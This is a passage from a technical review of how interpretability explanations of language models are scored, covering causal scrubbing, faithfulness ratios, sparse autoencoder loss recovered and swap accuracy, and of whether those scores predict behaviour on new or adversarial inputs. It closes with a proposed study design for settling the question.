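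Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, found a stronger separation between prediction and cause. They trained 270 small transformers to classify strings of brackets. The models could learn either of two rules, that a string has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets or that its brackets are also properly nested, because every training string satisfied both rules or neither. All the models learned the training data almost perfectly, so only new strings could show which rule each had learned. One such string is "())(", which has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets but isn't properly nested.

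Before testing a model on unfamiliar strings, one can examine how its heads attend to familiar ones. Some heads distinguished positions where closing brackets had so far outnumbered opening ones, which matters only for the nesting rule. Among the 180 models with two or three layers, 96% of those with such a head later rejected most of the improperly nested strings. Of all the models that rejected most of these strings, 68% had such a head. The 96% is partly because few two-layer models learned the counting rule, but Li and colleagues found that attention patterns improved the forecasts even after accounting for model size and training settings.

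They then forced the heads to spread their attention evenly. If the pattern implemented the nesting rule, this should have made the models worse at applying it. Changing one type of head did make the models worse, but changing the most common type made them better. Those heads were a reliable sign of the nesting rule even though they interfered with it. In a second experiment, with 79 models that turned English statements into questions, a similar attention pattern predicted which grammatical rule a model would follow, but disabling the pattern left behaviour on new sentences essentially unchanged.

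These results don't directly contradict those of Huang and colleagues, because the two groups forecast different things. Huang and colleagues predicted which answers a single model would get wrong, so they needed a signal that changes with the answer from prompt to prompt. Li and colleagues predicted which rule a whole model had learned, so a consistent by-product of learning the rule was enough.

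Their forecasts also come closer to real prediction, since they used only the models' activity on familiar inputs. But Li and colleagues could check that the pattern was a reliable sign only because they had trained many similar models and could see how each behaved. Developers of a large language model usually have only one or a few, and training hundreds more to establish what an attention pattern predicts would be far too expensive.

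## What loss recovered and faithfulness scores measure

Predicting a model's errors on unfamiliar prompts takes a lot of work, so most papers on mechanistic explanations report a simpler score. Researchers ablate or scramble whatever an explanation treats as irrelevant and measure how much of the model's performance remains. Faithfulness ratios and loss recovered both work this way, though "loss recovered" refers to two different calculations, one for explanations and one for sparse autoencoders.

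The loss on an input is −log(p), where p is the probability the model gives to the right answer. The loss is 0.11 when p is 90% and 6.9 when p is 0.1%, so a few confident mistakes can account for most of the average loss.

### How causal scrubbing works

Ordinary ablations can show which components matter but reveal little about what information those components carry. *Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing* (Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues at Redwood Research, 2022) proposed a way to test both.

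Suppose a network receives three numbers and should answer "yes" if either of the first two is above 3. Someone proposes that part A checks the first number, part B checks the second, part D combines the results, and part C is irrelevant. Causal scrubbing tests this in five steps:

1. **State the explanation as a graph.** Each node is a quantity such as "first number above 3", matched to the part of the network that supposedly computes it.
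2. **Choose a reference input.** For (5, 6, 7), the right answer is "yes".
3. **Resample, working back from the output.** D's activity should depend only on the answer, so any other "yes" input can stand in, such as (8, 0, 4). A has to match (8, 0, 4) only on whether the first number is above 3, so its activity can come from (6, 9, 1). The second number in (8, 0, 4) is not above 3, so B's activity can come from (7, 2, 5). C's activity can come from any input.
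4. **Recompute the output** from this mixture of activity.
5. **Measure the loss** against the right answer for the reference input, then average over many reference inputs.

If the explanation is right, the average loss should stay the same. The full test is often impractical because each path through the network needs its own copy of the input, and the number of paths grows exponentially with the number of layers. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, still lists the test as one of two popular ways to check that a circuit causes a behaviour, alongside swapping internal variables between inputs.

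The score is

loss recovered = (baseline loss − scrubbed loss) / (baseline loss − model loss)

Chan and colleagues create the baseline by shuffling the model's outputs among the inputs, so that outputs are unrelated to inputs. The score can be negative or exceed 100%, and they warn that it is "not very meaningful as a fraction".

### An explanation that did worse than a constant guess

Chan and colleagues tried the method on a three-layer transformer that classifies strings of up to 40 brackets as balanced or unbalanced. A balanced string has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets (the count test) and, when read from right to left, never has more opening than closing brackets (the depth test). They believed that a head in the first layer computes the share of opening brackets between each position and the end of the string, and that two later heads use this share for the count test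 and a third uses it for the depth test.

| What the explanation specifies | Loss | Loss recovered | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing swapped (the model itself) | 0.0003 | 100% | 100% |
| Which heads apply the count and depth tests | 0.52 | 88% | 88% |
| The same, with a count test that also requires an opening bracket at the start | 0.30 | 93% | 91% |
| Also how the count heads get their information | 0.53 | 88% | 87% |
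| Instead, how the depth head gets its information | 0.68 | 84% | 88% |
| How all three heads get their information | 1.22 | 72% | 82% |
| Outputs shuffled (the baseline) | 4.30 | 0% | 61% |

A score of 72% sounds respectable for the most complete version. But only 26% of the strings were balanced, so a program that ignores the string and always gives "balanced" a probability of 26% has a loss of

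−(0.26 · log 0.26 + 0.74 · log 0.74) ≈ 0.573

The explained model's loss is more than twice that. By the same formula, the constant guess would score 87%.

The score looks good because the baseline loss is so high. The model is nearly certain of almost every answer, and shuffling makes it wrong on 39% of strings. A baseline loss of 4.30 therefore implies an average loss of about 11 on each wrong answer, the same as giving the correct answer a probability of 1 in 60,000. If the constant guess were the baseline, the most complete explanation would score −113% and the best partial one 48%.

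The Redwood researchers acknowledged the comparison and said they should probably have included it, but they still considered the explanation meaningful. Scrubbing mixes up some of the model's evidence without lowering its confidence, so the scrubbed model makes a few mistakes that add heavily to the loss. The researchers expected that rescaling its outputs to be less confident would bring the loss well below that of a constant guess. The accuracy figures support them, since the scrubbed model was right 82% of the time, compared with 74% for always answering "unbalanced". One critic replied that, without much more justification, nobody else should be expected to care about a result worse than a constant guess. The defence shows that the explanation captures something about the model, but it gives no reason to read 72% as the share of the mechanism that the researchers understood.

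Comparisons between scores are more useful, though the differences can be small. The count test without the opening-bracket condition is the wrong test, yet it scored 88%. The researchers noted that this score alone would not have shown that anything was missing. They also fed the count heads the first-layer head's output from random strings, which removes a central step of the explanation. The score fell only from 88% to 84%.

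A score can also rise without the explanation getting better. The depth head combines evidence from up to 40 positions, and a false alarm at any of them can make it answer "unbalanced". Scrubbing draws each position's activity from a different string, so if 2% of draws carried a false alarm, 55% of the longest strings would contain at least one. An early version of the depth explanation scored 77% this way. The researchers then split each position's activity into four parts and drew each part from a different string, and the score rose to 84% because the finer mixing weakened the false alarms. They concluded that the gain was not legitimate, because the more detailed explanation also allows all four parts to come from the same string, which gives 77% again.

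### When opposite errors cancel

*Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* (2023) applies the method to small programs whose workings are known. For a program that adds four digits in a fixed order, the researchers tested all 24 possible orders as explanations, and the loss rose with the number of steps an explanation got wrong. But they also constructed false explanations that got perfect scores.

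In one case, a program meant to add up a list of numbers always gives an answer that is 2 too high. The last number in each list is either 1 or −1. To test the false claim that the program ignores this last number, scrubbing replaces it at random.

| Share of cases | Last number | Replacement | Error after scrubbing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 or −1 | The same | 2 |
| 25% | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| 25% | −1 | 1 | 4 |

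The average error is still 2, the same as the program's, so the false explanation recovers 100% of the loss. The problem would be obvious from individual lists. This kind of cancellation can only happen when the model makes mistakes, because scrubbing can't improve on a perfect answer. It is therefore a particular risk when explaining a model's failures.

A false explanation can even make the scrubbed model look better than the original. *Causal scrubbing*, Redwood's appendix on the method, gives an example in which a model is asked for a bit it cannot compute. In easy mode, a right guess earns 2 points and a wrong one loses 1. In hard mode, a right guess earns 10 and a wrong one loses 20. The model therefore guesses in easy mode and answers "I don't know", for no points, in hard mode. If the modes are equally common, it averages 0.25 points.

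Suppose someone claims that the model outputs its guess in easy mode and the right answer in hard mode. To scrub a hard case whose right answer is 1, the experimenter may use any input to which the claim assigns the value 1. Half of these are easy cases in which the model guessed 1. Swapping in one of these replaces "I don't know" with a right answer worth 10 points. The average rises to about 2.6 points, roughly ten times the original, because the experimenter used the right answers to choose the swaps.

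### Scoring the worst allowed experiment

An explanation permits many sets of swaps, and if it is true, none of them should change the result. Causal scrubbing makes all the permitted swaps at random and averages the results. In the discussion of the 2023 post, one of the method's developers suggested letting an adversary choose the permitted set of swaps that makes the explanation look worst.

In the adding example, the adversary would always replace the last number with 1. The error would be 2 on half of the lists and 4 on the other half, averaging 3, which exposes the false claim. The same approach settles the dispute over the depth head, since the adversary would ask for the four parts to be drawn together. One of the post's authors agreed that using an adversary would avoid their main counterexamples, but expected a maximum to be less informative than an average about how wrong an explanation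 is.

An unrestricted adversary can also make a good explanation score badly. Bushnaq and colleagues, who search for harmful ablations of a language model's weights, point out that supposedly inactive pieces each add a little noise. Suppose 50 such pieces contribute 0.01 each and another 50 contribute -0.01 each, so that they sum to zero. Removing a random selection typically shifts the total by about 0.05, but an adversary that removes every negative piece shifts it by 0.5. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore make their adversary use the same choice for a whole batch of inputs. This exposes systematic flaws in the explanation but is less likely to catch a failure confined to one input.

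### Loss recovered for sparse autoencoders

Researchers who train sparse autoencoders use the same name for a different test. They splice the autoencoder into the language model, so that later layers receive its reconstruction instead of the original activity, and measure how well the model still predicts text. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) gives the usual formula, which can be written as

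loss recovered = (loss with activity set to zero − loss with reconstruction) / (loss with activity set to zero − model loss)

Loss recovered is 100% for a perfect reconstruction and 0% for an autoencoder that always outputs zeros. Calculating it doesn't require describing any feature, so the score would be the same if every feature had a wrong label. In causal scrubbing, by contrast, the descriptions determine which swaps are allowed.

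The baseline, which sets the residual stream to zero at some layer, is easy to beat because it removes nearly everything the model has computed and makes the loss enormous. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) describes an autoencoder with 16 million features for GPT-4 that scored 98.2% against this baseline. But when the autoencoder's reconstruction replaced the residual stream, GPT-4 predicted text only as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute.

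For example, suppose the model's loss is 3.0, rising to 3.2 with the autoencoder's reconstruction and to 13.0 with zeros. The score is then (13.0 − 3.2) / (13.0 − 3.0), or 98%. If the baseline is instead mean ablation, with a loss of 5.0, the same autoencoder scores (5.0 − 3.2) / (5.0 − 3.0), or 90%.

Some researchers avoid the zero baseline by reporting the increase in loss directly, as *Gemma Scope* (2024) does for its autoencoders. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) measured increases between 0.08 and 0.24 in nine language models. An increase of 0.08 lowers the typical probability of the right token by about 8%, and an increase of 0.24 lowers it by about 21%. Some papers, such as *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), still use the zero baseline.

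The benchmark *SAEBench* (2025) treats a good balance between few active features and low loss as necessary but not sufficient. Small gains on these measures do not reliably improve results on the tasks people want interpretable features for.

### One circuit, many faithfulness scores

Faithfulness ratios depend more on how the experimenter switches off the rest of the model than on an arbitrary baseline. Miller and colleagues list six choices, including which values to insert, whether to ablate whole components or single connections, and whether to treat word positions separately. No two of the seven published studies they compared made the same choices.

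They then varied the test for GPT-2's name circuit, which Wang and colleagues had scored at 87%.

| Change to the test | Effect on faithfulness |
|---|---|
| Ablate connections instead of whole heads | Substantially higher |
| Use resample ablation instead of mean ablation | Lower, clearly so only for whole heads |
| Ignore the word positions the circuit specifies | Lower |
| Average over more reference prompts | Higher |
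| Use only prompts that mention the right name second | Higher than when it comes first |

Some combinations gave scores above 100% and others below 0%. Ablating a head changes what it sends to every later component, whereas ablating a connection changes what it sends to only one. Wang and colleagues had described their circuit as connections at particular word positions, so ablating connections at those positions matches their claim most closely. The median score under that test was well over 100%.

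Scores also varied widely between prompts. The middle half spanned up to 50 percentage points, and a few outliers reached tens of thousands of percent. The ratio becomes very large when the model barely prefers one name. If the model's logit difference is 0.01 and the circuit's is 3, faithfulness on that prompt is 30,000%. A small disturbance would change the model's answer on such prompts, so a score that becomes meaningless there is of little use for predicting errors.

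Even the lowest possible score depends on the type of ablation. For a circuit that recalls which of three sports an athlete plays, mean-ablating the entire model reduced accuracy to about 33%, the same as guessing. Resample ablation reduced it to 0%, because the donor prompt always named an athlete from a different sport and the model gave that sport.

Miller and colleagues argue that there is often no single correct score. They examined a tiny transformer compiled from a known program, which calculates the proportion of tokens so far that are "x". One of its connections carries only the positions of the tokens. Resample ablation leaves that information intact, because positions are the same in every input, so the connection seems unnecessary. Zero ablation destroys the information, so the connection seems essential. Three automatic methods for finding circuits had seemed imperfect when compared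 with the zero-ablation answer, but all three recovered the resample-ablation answer exactly.

The choice of ablation can also change a study's conclusion. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, circuits did slightly better on words about as frequent as those used to find them. This advantage was statistically significant in every model under resample ablation but in none under mean ablation.

Redwood's researchers prefer resampling because it preserves a component's normal variation. In an appendix, they imagine a model trained with random parts disabled, in which a spare part has learned to take over when another outputs zero. Zero ablation activates the spare, so the original part seems to have done nothing. Under resampling, the original part keeps sending plausible but wrong signals, and performance drops. Gao and colleagues, who used mean ablation for their bracket-counting circuit, found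 resampling a much harder test to pass, even when they resampled only the parts outside the circuit. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) lists a more lenient option, which is to insert whatever constant gives the lowest loss.

A high faithfulness score also doesn't show whether the model has other ways to do the task. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) therefore adds a completeness score, the performance that remains after ablating the circuit itself. The ideal value is 0. A name circuit that omits the backup heads could be faithful but score poorly on completeness, because those heads would take over the copying when the circuit is ablated.

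### What an average leaves out

All of these scores average over inputs that the researchers chose. Suppose an explanation matches the model exactly on 999 inputs in 1,000 and does no better than the baseline on the last one. If the gap between baseline and model is the same on every input, the explanation scores 99.9%. If an attacker sends only inputs like the last one, it scores 0%. Similarly, an autoencoder that raises the average loss by 0.08 could be slightly worse on every token, or it could leave 99 tokens in 100 unchanged and add 8 to the loss on the other, which makes the correct token there about 3,000 times less probable.

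The choice of inputs can keep an explanation from being tested on difficult cases, as happened with the bracket checker. The model's training data included strings designed to fool other models, and it was less accurate on those. Chan and colleagues left them out and measured loss recovered only on random strings, which the model classified almost perfectly. They say they did this mostly for convenience, and that the harder strings might need a somewhat different explanation.

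Few of the random strings passed the count test but failed the depth test, as "())(()" does. An explanation that omitted the depth test would allow such a string to be swapped for a balanced one, but that would rarely happen, so the score would barely drop. An attacker would try such strings first on a model that only counted brackets. The explanation also simplified the first-layer head, whose attention is less even than the explanation implies. The researchers suggest that modelling those irregularities could help predict adversarial examples. Doing so would improve the score on random strings very little.

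Even a perfect score cannot show which procedure a model uses if several procedures agree on every test input. *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* therefore warns that an explanation should reassure us only as much as the most harmful procedure compatible with it would.

Comparing the two models' outputs input by input, rather than their average losses, would reveal more of these differences. Redwood's researchers resisted this because it penalises an explanation for failing to reproduce random noise. In the discussion of the 2023 post, a critic replied that activity that looks like noise on one set of inputs may matter on another. A leftover memorised rule might have no net effect on the test data but ruin the model's answers on other inputs. The critic's argument is stronger when the aim is to predict behaviour on new inputs, because the average loss on the original inputs doesn't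 show whether the discarded activity will stay harmless.

One of causal scrubbing's developers later regretted assuming that the meaning of its scores was clear. The developer proposed using the scores to search for explanations, then judging those explanations by whether people could use them for tasks such as constructing adversarial examples.

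## Whether high scores go with good predictions

Few researchers have measured both how well an explanation scores and how well it predicts model behaviour. Those who did mostly tested predictions on inputs similar to the ones they used for scoring.

### Choosing between two circuits of equal size

Geng and colleagues asked whether faithfulness picks the better of two circuits. They compared only circuits of the same size, because a larger circuit might do better simply by keeping more of the model. They measured two things for each circuit:

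- **Faithfulness** on 100 validation prompts. A circuit scores higher the smaller the KL divergence between its output and the model's.
- **Agreement** on 100 fresh prompts. This is how often the circuit gives the same answer as the intact model, including the model's mistakes. For the greater-than task, they instead counted how often the circuit chose a later year than the starting one.

A pair is misranked if the circuit with the higher faithfulness does worse on the fresh prompts. Suppose circuit A has an average divergence of 0.30 and agrees with the model on 97 fresh prompts, while circuit B has an average divergence of 0.25 and agrees on 94. B has the higher faithfulness because its divergence is lower, but it agrees with the model on fewer prompts, so the pair is misranked.

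Geng and colleagues started from published circuits to test the score separately from any method of finding circuits. They replaced between one component and three-quarters of each circuit with components from outside it, then compared the edited versions with each other. The table shows the share of pairs that faithfulness misranked under each type of ablation. The test on fresh prompts always used resample ablation.

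| Task | Resample | Mean | Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names | 6.1% | 24.7% | 19.5% |
| Greater-than | 4.4% | 6.2% | 53.4% |
| Docstrings | 5.6% | 12.7% | 18.6% |
| Acronyms | 7.8% | 20.2% | 33.8% |

For the greater-than circuits, the zero-ablation score ranked pairs of circuits correctly less than half the time. In the misranked pairs, the higher-scoring circuit did worse on new prompts by an average of 25.5 percentage points. The score also failed on some small models built to contain a known mechanism. In one of them, it ranked an edited rival above the true mechanism in 72% of comparisons, and those rivals agreed with the model 61 percentage points less often than the true mechanism did.

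These figures are somewhat unfair to zero ablation because the tests on fresh prompts used resampling. The zero-ablation score would probably have looked better if those tests had used zeros. The results show that behaviour under one ablation is a poor guide to behaviour under another, but they don't show which ablation better reflects how the intact model works.

### Circuits found automatically

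Geng and colleagues then compared circuits found by four automated methods. ACDC removes connections whose replacement barely changes the output. EAP estimates each connection's effect from gradients, and EAP-IG refines the estimate by averaging gradients over several intermediate inputs. Edge-SP learns which connections to keep by optimisation. The researchers ran each method 30 times per task and compared only circuits from the same method and task.

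| Method | Misranked, resample | Misranked, mean | Misranked, zero | Average loss under resampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 15.9% | 23.1% | 44.1% | 1.8 points |
| EAP-IG | 24.4% | 46.2% | 37.6% | 1.1 points |
| ACDC | 20.6% | 25.2% | 39.9% | 0.9 points |
| Edge-SP | 13.2% | 18.8% | 42.9% | 2.0 points |

The last column shows how much worse the favoured circuit did on fresh prompts, averaged over the misranked pairs.

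The misranking rates understate how often the score is wrong when one circuit is better, because ties count towards the total but not as errors. If 20 of 100 pairs are ties and the score misranks another 20, the reported rate is 20%, but the score is wrong on 25% of the 80 pairs that aren't ties.

However, some of the errors may be noise. The researchers ran each of the 100 fresh prompts with three donors, so a loss of one percentage point can come from 3 runs in 300. They set no minimum difference in these comparisons, so a circuit may have counted as worse only because of which prompts happened to be used.

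Large losses were rare when the score and the test used the same ablation. Among the edited versions of the four published circuits, resampling misranked 333 of 50,535 pairs (0.7%) with a loss of at least 5 points, while zero ablation did so for 10,607 (21%). Faithfulness under a matching ablation therefore seems useful for rejecting bad circuits, but much less useful for choosing between good ones.

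Using a different score hardly helped. When the researchers pooled the automatically found circuits, under resampling KL divergence misranked 18.0% of pairs, logit difference 16.4% and probability difference 17.6%. Across all three ablations, all three scores ranked the worse circuit as better in 1,354 of 15,948 comparisons, so agreement between scores does not guarantee the right choice.

### Restoring a circuit's surroundings

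Some misrankings could arise because divergence and agreement measure different things. If the model gives "Mary" a probability of 90% and the circuit gives it 55%, their answers agree but the divergence is substantial. Geng and colleagues also suspected context distortion, in which ablating the rest of the model changes the circuit's inputs.

Suppose circuit A reads an outside signal that a name should come next. Replacing that signal with a donor's value might make A less confident without changing its answers, which would increase its divergence. If circuit B doesn't read the signal, its divergence could stay lower than A's even if it gives more wrong answers.

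To test this explanation, they chose 100 misranked pairs in which the circuits differed by at least 0.5 points and faithfulness ranked the wrong circuit higher on both sets of prompts. They restored some of the signals outside the circuits to their values in the intact model, left the circuits unchanged, and measured faithfulness again. For each pair, they tried up to 50 random selections of signals, ranging from 80% down to 5% of the eligible groups. They counted a pair as repaired if the same selection reversed the ranking on both the validation prompts and the held-out prompts.

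They repaired 96 of the 100 pairs. In 60 cases, restoring about 5% of the groups, typically 17 connections, was enough. The wrong choices therefore depended on parts of the model outside the circuit, sometimes on a small number of them.

But rankings of similar circuits may be easy to reverse in either direction, especially with 50 attempts. Running the same search on correctly ranked pairs would be a control. If restored signals reversed those rankings just as often, the experiment would show only that rankings are easy to reverse. If they rarely did, it would be good evidence that ablation makes the score favour worse circuits. Geng and colleagues don't propose restoration as a better score, because the restored signals may give a circuit information it couldn't compute itself.

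### From fresh prompts to shifted ones

The fresh prompts came from the same tasks and templates as the validation prompts, and the name prompts always put the two names in the same order. The researchers also tested every circuit with the rest of the model ablated. Nobody had to predict an answer from a description, and no prompt was designed to exploit the mechanism. A circuit could therefore rank first on both measures and still miss most of the effect of the repeated-name attack. The published name circuit misses most of that effect because of S2 Hacking.

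Rai and colleagues tested circuits from one variant of a task on related variants. They released each circuit's faithfulness scores on its own variant and on the related ones, at ten circuit sizes. Anyone could use these data to help check whether circuits that score higher on their own prompts also score higher on shifted inputs.

Good methods produce circuits whose scores vary too little to make a correlation easy to study. With 5% of the model's connections, all 69 scores for EAP-IG circuits on their own prompts were above 0.3, and the median was 0.90. EAP circuits varied more, with 17 of 59 scores below 0.3 and four at or below zero. Including these weak circuits would make a correlation easier to find but less useful, because the score alone is enough to reject a circuit that does no better than a fully ablated model.

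### Passing a swap test without forecasting errors

Interchange intervention accuracy is more clearly related to prediction, at least up to a point. Huang and colleagues forecast a model's errors from its internal variables, and compared this score with forecasting skill for variables in different layers and with different numbers of dimensions. Variables with higher scores generally gave better forecasts, but once scores approached 1, further increases no longer helped. Some variables in early layers had very high scores and still forecast errors poorly.

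This can happen because swap accuracy doesn't cover the model's failures. Huang and colleagues located the variables using pairs of prompts that the model answers correctly. A high score shows that a variable controls the answer when the model succeeds, but not that the variable differs when the model fails.

Suppose the model wrongly places Cotonou, a city in Benin, in Togo. In an early layer, the activity at "Cotonou" may represent little more than the city's name. Copying that activity into a prompt about Lima that the model answers correctly is much like replacing "Lima" with "Cotonou" in the text, so the model outputs "Togo" again. Because this matches the original answer, the method predicts that the original answer is right. The same variable would pass the swap test on every city for which the model gives the right country.

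A variable in a later layer may represent the country instead of the city, and that representation may be weak or unclear when the model has trouble recalling the country. The later variable could therefore forecast the error even though its swap accuracy is no higher than the early variable's. Huang and colleagues suggest using forecasting skill to choose between variables with similar swap accuracy.

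The paper describes the comparison as covering familiar prompts and the early variables as poor predictors on unfamiliar ones, so it is unclear how far the overall correlation holds there.

High swap accuracy can also come from the method that translates between a network and an algorithm. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) compares three kinds of translation: using the activity as it is, rotating it, and passing it through a flexible neural network. More flexible translations can match an algorithm even to networks that don't solve the task, and such a match can't help predict when the network will succeed. Huang and colleagues used linear directions, which leave less room for such matches. Swap accuracies from methods with different flexibility are not directly comparable.

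### Reconstruction and usefulness

Researchers studying sparse autoencoders have mostly compared loss recovered with how useful the features are, for example for isolating a concept or editing a fact. These comparisons are only indirect evidence about prediction, but an autoencoder is unlikely to support good predictions if its features do not isolate the model's concepts.

*SAEBench* compares over 200 autoencoders of seven designs using eight measures. The Matryoshka design, which learns features at several levels of generality, recovered less loss than two of the leading designs but did best on five of the eight measures at typical numbers of active features. Increasing the number of available features from about 4,000 to 65,000 generally improved loss recovered but made most designs worse at separating concepts. A likely reason is that larger autoencoders split general features into narrower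 ones.

Some of the usefulness measures are unreliable, however. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) tested six of them, partly on artificial data with known features. One, spurious correlation removal, measures whether deleting features removes a bias from a classifier. It ranked a perfect autoencoder, built from the true features, below 11 of 35 trained ones. When 50 or more features were deleted, another measure, targeted probe perturbation, gave autoencoders lower scores the longer they trained.

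So disagreement with either of these measures is weak evidence against loss recovered. But Matryoshka's advantage also appeared in tests that did better in Chanin's checks, including one that edits a fact about a city, such as its country, without changing its other attributes.

Chanin also found that the benchmark measures gave moderately similar rankings of very different autoencoders (average rank correlation 0.44), but almost unrelated rankings of similar ones (0.08). Reconstruction error was the steadiest measure, so a small improvement in reconstruction may be real, but current benchmarks can't reliably show whether it makes the features more useful.

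### Good reconstruction with the wrong features

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, measured reconstruction by the share of variance explained:

variance explained = 1 − (average squared reconstruction error / variance of the activity)

In one study, researchers generated activity from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. When some features were much more common than others, all four designs they tested explained 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features and the fourth recovered 43%.

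The autoencoders had found almost only the most common features. An autoencoder can therefore score well while missing a rare feature that an adversarial input depends on.

Korznikov and colleagues then trained autoencoders on activity from Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B while restricting what the autoencoders could learn. An autoencoder's encoder determines when each feature is active, and its decoder gives each feature a direction. They fixed the encoder's directions at random values in one baseline and the decoder's in another. In a third, they let the decoder's directions change but kept their cosine similarity to the random starting directions at 0.8 or above.

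The third baseline explained 79% of the variance, against 85% for an ordinary autoencoder of the same design. In another design, it matched or exceeded the ordinary autoencoder at editing facts. Language models using its feature descriptions predicted activity with 88% accuracy, against 90% for the ordinary autoencoder.

Korznikov and colleagues conclude that current scores can't certify that an autoencoder has learned meaningful features. However, the third baseline isn't really random. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can be written as

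new direction = 0.8 · starting direction + 0.6 · learned direction

where each direction has length 1. This leaves considerable room for learning. The two fully fixed baselines are a cleaner comparison, and they did clearly worse. They explained only 58% and 60% of the variance, and their fact-editing scores were about 0.6, compared with 0.72 to 0.74 for ordinary autoencoders. So very poor reconstruction did go with less useful features, while the gap between 79% and 85% was no guide to how well the features could edit facts.

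### Descriptions that predict activity but not effects

In *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) compared a different score with usefulness. They trained 90 autoencoders on three language models and scored them by how accurately a language model could predict feature activity from descriptions. They measured usefulness by steering, which means adding a feature's direction to the model's activity so that its text reflects the described concept. A judge rated whether the text expressed the concept, followed the instruction and read fluently.

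To compare the two rankings, they used Kendall's tau, which can be written without ties as

tau = (pairs ranked the same way − pairs ranked oppositely) / all pairs

The correlation between description quality and steering performance was 0.30, with a 95% interval from 0.16 to 0.42. Ignoring ties, the autoencoder with the better descriptions also steered better in about 65% of pairs. The correlation was strongest in autoencoders with about 50 active features per token (0.54). At about 520 active features it was −0.22, though this could easily be due to chance. When the researchers selected the features that most changed the model's next-token probabilities, the overall correlation disappeared.

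A description can therefore predict when a feature is active without showing what the feature does to the output.

### When a score is enough

The evidence supports using a score in place of a prediction test only to reject much worse explanations, and only when the new inputs come from the same source as the old ones and the scoring uses the same ablation that the prediction test would. If two circuits have similar scores, running both on fresh prompts is a better way to choose between them. A score near the top of its range does not show that an explanation will predict behaviour on shifted inputs, and none of these studies supports using a score to predict behaviour on adversarial inputs.

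### A study that could settle the question

A better test would score many explanations and then use every one of them to predict the model's behaviour on the same difficult inputs. It could work as follows:

1. Collect circuits with written descriptions for dozens of tasks. Include published circuits, automatically found ones and deliberately damaged ones, so that the scores vary. Some of the models should follow known programs, so that a correct explanation is available.
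2. Fix the scoring rules in advance. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) breaks such rules down into which comparisons to make, how to assess each one, and how to combine the results. Most criteria take an average, while others use a correlation, so choosing between them after seeing the results could change the conclusion.
3. Build one set of inputs for each task, containing fresh prompts, shifted prompts and attacks. Derive some attacks from each explanation and find others by search, without using any explanation. Test every explanation on the whole set, so that each one also faces the attacks derived from its rivals.
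4. Register predictions before anyone runs the intact model on these inputs. One prediction should come from running the isolated circuit. Another should come from a reader who sees only the written description and predicts both the answer and the size of any change in the logit difference.
5. Ask other readers to make the same predictions without the description, and measure how much the description helps.

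The last step adapts a proposal from *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) that a language model's explanation of its own answer is faithful if it helps an observer predict the model's answers to related questions. For a circuit, if readers predict 70% of the model's answers correctly without the circuit's description and 82% with it, the description adds 12 percentage points. Many of the inputs should be ones where the model makes mistakes or the rival explanations predict different answers, since readers can often guess the model's other answers from the task alone.

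Researchers could then calculate the correlation between the scores and these gains, separately for fresh, shifted and adversarial inputs. They would need about 85 independent explanations to have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.3 at the usual 5% significance level, or about 30 for a correlation of 0.5. Circuits for the same task tend to succeed and fail together, so adding tasks would help more than adding circuits per task.

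They would also need to compare explanations within each task. The invented results below show why:

| Explanation | Faithfulness | Gain from the description |
|---|---|---|
| Easy task, circuit A | 0.90 | 15 points |
| Easy task, circuit B | 0.95 | 13 points |
| Hard task, circuit C | 0.50 | 4 points |
| Hard task, circuit D | 0.55 | 2 points |

Across all four circuits, higher faithfulness goes with a larger gain. But within each of the two tasks, the circuit with the higher faithfulness score has the less helpful description, so using faithfulness to choose between explanations of the same behaviour would lead to the wrong choice. Wang, Hu and colleagues reduced this problem for autoencoders by also comparing them within groups that had the same design, language model or number of active features.

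If the correlation within tasks remained high on adversarial inputs, researchers could use the score to choose explanations for similar tasks without building new attacks each time. If it were high on fresh prompts but near zero on attacks, the score would be useful only for ordinary inputs. The study might also find that no explanation helps readers predict the effects of attacks, whatever its score. Researchers would then need to develop better explanations before a score could help them choose one.
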